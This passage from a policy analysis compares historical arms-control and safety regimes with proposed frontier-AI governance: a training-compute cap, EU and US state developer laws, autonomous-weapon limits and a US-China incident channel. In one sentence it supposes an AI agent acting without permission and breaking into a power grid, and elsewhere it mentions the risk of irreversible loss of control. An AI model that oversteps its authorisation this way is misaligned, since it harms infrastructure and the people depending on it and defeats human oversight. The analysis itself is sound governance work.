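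Financial interests make these opinions harder to interpret. McNamara observes that AI experts have closer commercial ties than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. An executive who warns that AI will soon surpass people is also advertising a product, and one who dismisses the danger may be protecting that product from regulation. Surveys of academics only reduce this problem, because many academics also work with AI companies.

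Advanced AI partly meets the condition of expert agreement. Experts disagree about the chance of extinction, but when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, atmospheric scientists also disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose. The same standard should apply to both cases. If the disagreement over extinction counted as a dispute about the harm itself, the condition would be coded as not met.

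### The total, and the closest historical cases

Frontier AI fully meets one of the eight conditions, partly meets four and fails three. One way to find the most similar regimes is to compare their ratings with frontier AI's on each condition, counting one step between met and partly met and another between partly met and not met, then add up the steps. By this measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Baruch Plan are each two steps from frontier AI, though the Baruch Plan can be compared on only seven conditions. Every other regime is at least four steps away.

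| Condition | Frontier AI, late 2026 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Verifiability | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Available substitutes | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Separability | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Low military value | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Industry support | Partly met | Partly met | No code |
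| Great-power backing | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Expert agreement | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Grade | – | Moderate | None |

The count weights every condition equally, which nothing in the evidence justifies, and it is sensitive to how military value is coded. If that code rose to "partly met", the Montreal Protocol of 1987 would be as close to frontier AI as the two nuclear cases. Much of the disagreement over which precedent fits AI is therefore about how much armed forces need AI.

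The Baruch Plan failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty got a moderate grade, although their conditions were similar. The most important difference is that only the Baruch Plan would have required the great powers to go without the weapon. A rule that halted frontier training in the United States and China would resemble the Baruch Plan, because the country in second place would have to stop trying to catch up.

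## How the score depends on what is regulated

Regulating frontier AI resembles the Baruch Plan only if the rule would stop governments and companies from training better models. Most rules that governments have adopted or are negotiating require much less. The scores therefore differ widely among a cap on training, laws on frontier developers, limits on autonomous weapons, and a channel through which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other.

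### A cap on training runs

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would stay legal if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many calculations as the ban allows, and training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times as many.

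Under the draft, anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to register those chips and keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The threshold is so low because a hidden group of chips can keep working for years. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two other thresholds that often appear in proposals: a cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, and a training run of 10²⁵ calculations in total. The two are poorly matched, because a cluster just below the first threshold, about 100,000 H100s, would reach the second in three days. A training cap is therefore hard to enforce unless inspectors also track fairly small groups of chips.

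Al Ramiah and colleagues would enforce a pause with fines, the seizure of illegal chips, and hardware designed not to exceed a limit. Fines and seizures could deter a company but not a government that had decided to cheat. The draft treaty allows members to respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. Acheson's objection to Baruch's penalties applies here too, because using force against a great power would mean war.

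The cap gets the same codes as frontier AI in general. The draft's inspections might eventually make the cap easier to verify, but nobody has yet shown that they would work.

### Laws on frontier developers

Some governments already regulate the companies that train frontier models.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
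| California's SB 53, for developers that train with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, for similar developers | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

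None of these laws requires a licence before release, unlike the rules for airliners. The EU's law comes closest to requiring an independent audit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint outside experts to test a model, and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. The EU's fines are also much larger. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a violation in California.

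Verifiability is partly met because regulators can read a company's documents, but the company could hide a bad test result, as Boeing did. Audited models count as substitutes for unaudited ones, just as approved aircraft did for unsafe ones. The condition of low military value is met because the EU law exempts military uses, and neither state law stops armed forces from using a model.

The AI laws in California and the EU have only partial support from industry and great powers. Anthropic endorsed California's law, while Meta refused in 2025 to sign the code of practice that accompanies the EU's. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

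### Limits on autonomous weapons

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous because a human operator makes the decisions.

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is widely available and has countless civilian uses. But they think states might still agree to prohibit or regulate particular uses, especially if the rule is simple and the weapon isn't uniquely valuable. This fits what happened in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they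 gave up little by agreeing.

Autonomous drones are harder to limit because armies want them. Talks on limiting them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other states then proposed negotiating a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block it.

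On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

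The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. These states could leave the current forum, which requires consensus, and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1996. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

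Armies would also struggle to follow the rule in war. If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the drone must choose a target by itself or lose the chance to attack. The 1936 protocol put submarine commanders in a similar position. Separability is not met, because the same drone may be able to work with or without human approval. Verifiability is not met either, because the wreckage may not show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

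### The US-Chinese incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a statement from each government. Both describe the same plan, but neither defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

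In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two sides also still had to settle how quickly to report, what information to share and what to do if one side stayed silent (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

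The channel would be most clearly useful if an AI agent acted without permission. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick warning from Washington could help prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

The channel was not yet working when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. To Thema Online's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*, citing Reuters, says officials were still relying largely on direct contact. The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The separate AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place.

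Earlier communication channels between the United States and China were least reliable when relations were worst. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

A closer precedent is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, a much narrower category than "AI incidents".

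### The four measures compared

| Condition | Training cap | Developer laws | Autonomous-weapon limits | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Verifiability | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Available substitutes | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Separability | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Low military value | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
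| Industry support | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | No code |
| Great-power backing | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Expert agreement | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Closest historical case | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Civil aviation, 1944 | Submarine protocol, 1936 | US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 |

The incident channel trivially meets the substitutes condition because it leaves every use of AI available. It fails the verifiability condition because a government could hide an accident inside a laboratory for years, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The historical matches are based on what each rule requires rather than on the number of steps between codes. Counting steps would place the developer laws closest to the Montreal Protocol and the ban on blinding lasers, neither of which supervises companies in the same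 way.

To compare the measures, we count a condition as 1 if it is met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met, then average the coded conditions.

| Weighting | Training cap | Developer laws | Autonomous-weapon limits | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions equal | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Military value counts double | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Verifiability indispensable | Fails | 0.69 | Fails | Fails |

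The ranking stays the same when military value counts double, because the two leading measures don't require armed forces to give up anything important. If verifiability is required, only the developer laws pass and the other three measures cannot be ranked. That test would also have ruled out the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which earned a moderate grade. It is a poor test for the incident channel too, since a warning can help the country that receives it even if nobody can prove that the sender reports every accident.

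Small changes in the codes could change the order within the top two or the bottom two. If the channel's code for expert agreement rose to "met", its equal-weight score would rise to 0.71, above that of the developer laws. The weapon limits would tie with the training cap if their codes for separability and great-power backing both rose to "partly met". The gap between the top two and the bottom two is more robust. The training cap would have to improve by five steps to overtake the channel, even if the channel's codes stayed the same.

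### Whether easy measures reduce the gravest risks

The measures with the best scores also demand the least. A company could publish its safety framework, report every incident and still train a model that it cannot control. A government could send warnings promptly while its companies trained such models. Downs and colleagues would call such agreements shallow. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty without inspections may do little to restrain a state that wants to cheat.

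Civil aviation is the best evidence on the other side, because its regulators learned from crashes and near misses. Incident reports could improve AI in the same way if most failures are small and some give warning of larger ones. They would be much less useful if the first serious loss of control were irreversible.

Supporters of modest agreements can reply that these often prepare the way for stronger ones. Several earlier cases test that claim.

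| Modest start | What followed |
|---|---|
| Limits on oil discharges, 1954 | Compulsory separate ballast tanks, agreed in 1978 |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | Limits on CFCs in 1987 and an agreed phase-out in 1990 |
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Missile limits in 1972 and the destruction of missiles after 1987 |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germs, 1925 | Bans on possession in 1972 and 1993, only the second with inspections |
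| Rules on landmine use, 1980 | A ban in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China |
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Several great powers rejected its renewal in 1907 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Still no inspectors more than fifty years later |

Five of the seven modest agreements led to stronger rules, but this overstates the success rate because people tend to forget the ones that led nowhere. The stronger rules took from two years (for ozone) to 68 years (for chemical inspections) to arrive. In most cases, something besides the first agreement had changed by then, such as the discovery of the ozone hole or, for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the end of the Cold War.

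The ozone treaties most clearly show how an early agreement can help. The Vienna Convention gave negotiators a place to meet, and the Montreal Protocol then included an adjustment procedure that made its limits easy to tighten. The EU's AI law has a somewhat similar feature. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can update the law's compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

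The US-Chinese channel has no comparable procedure. Its value as a first step depends partly on whether the two governments use the accompanying dialogue to agree on rules for developers. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system.
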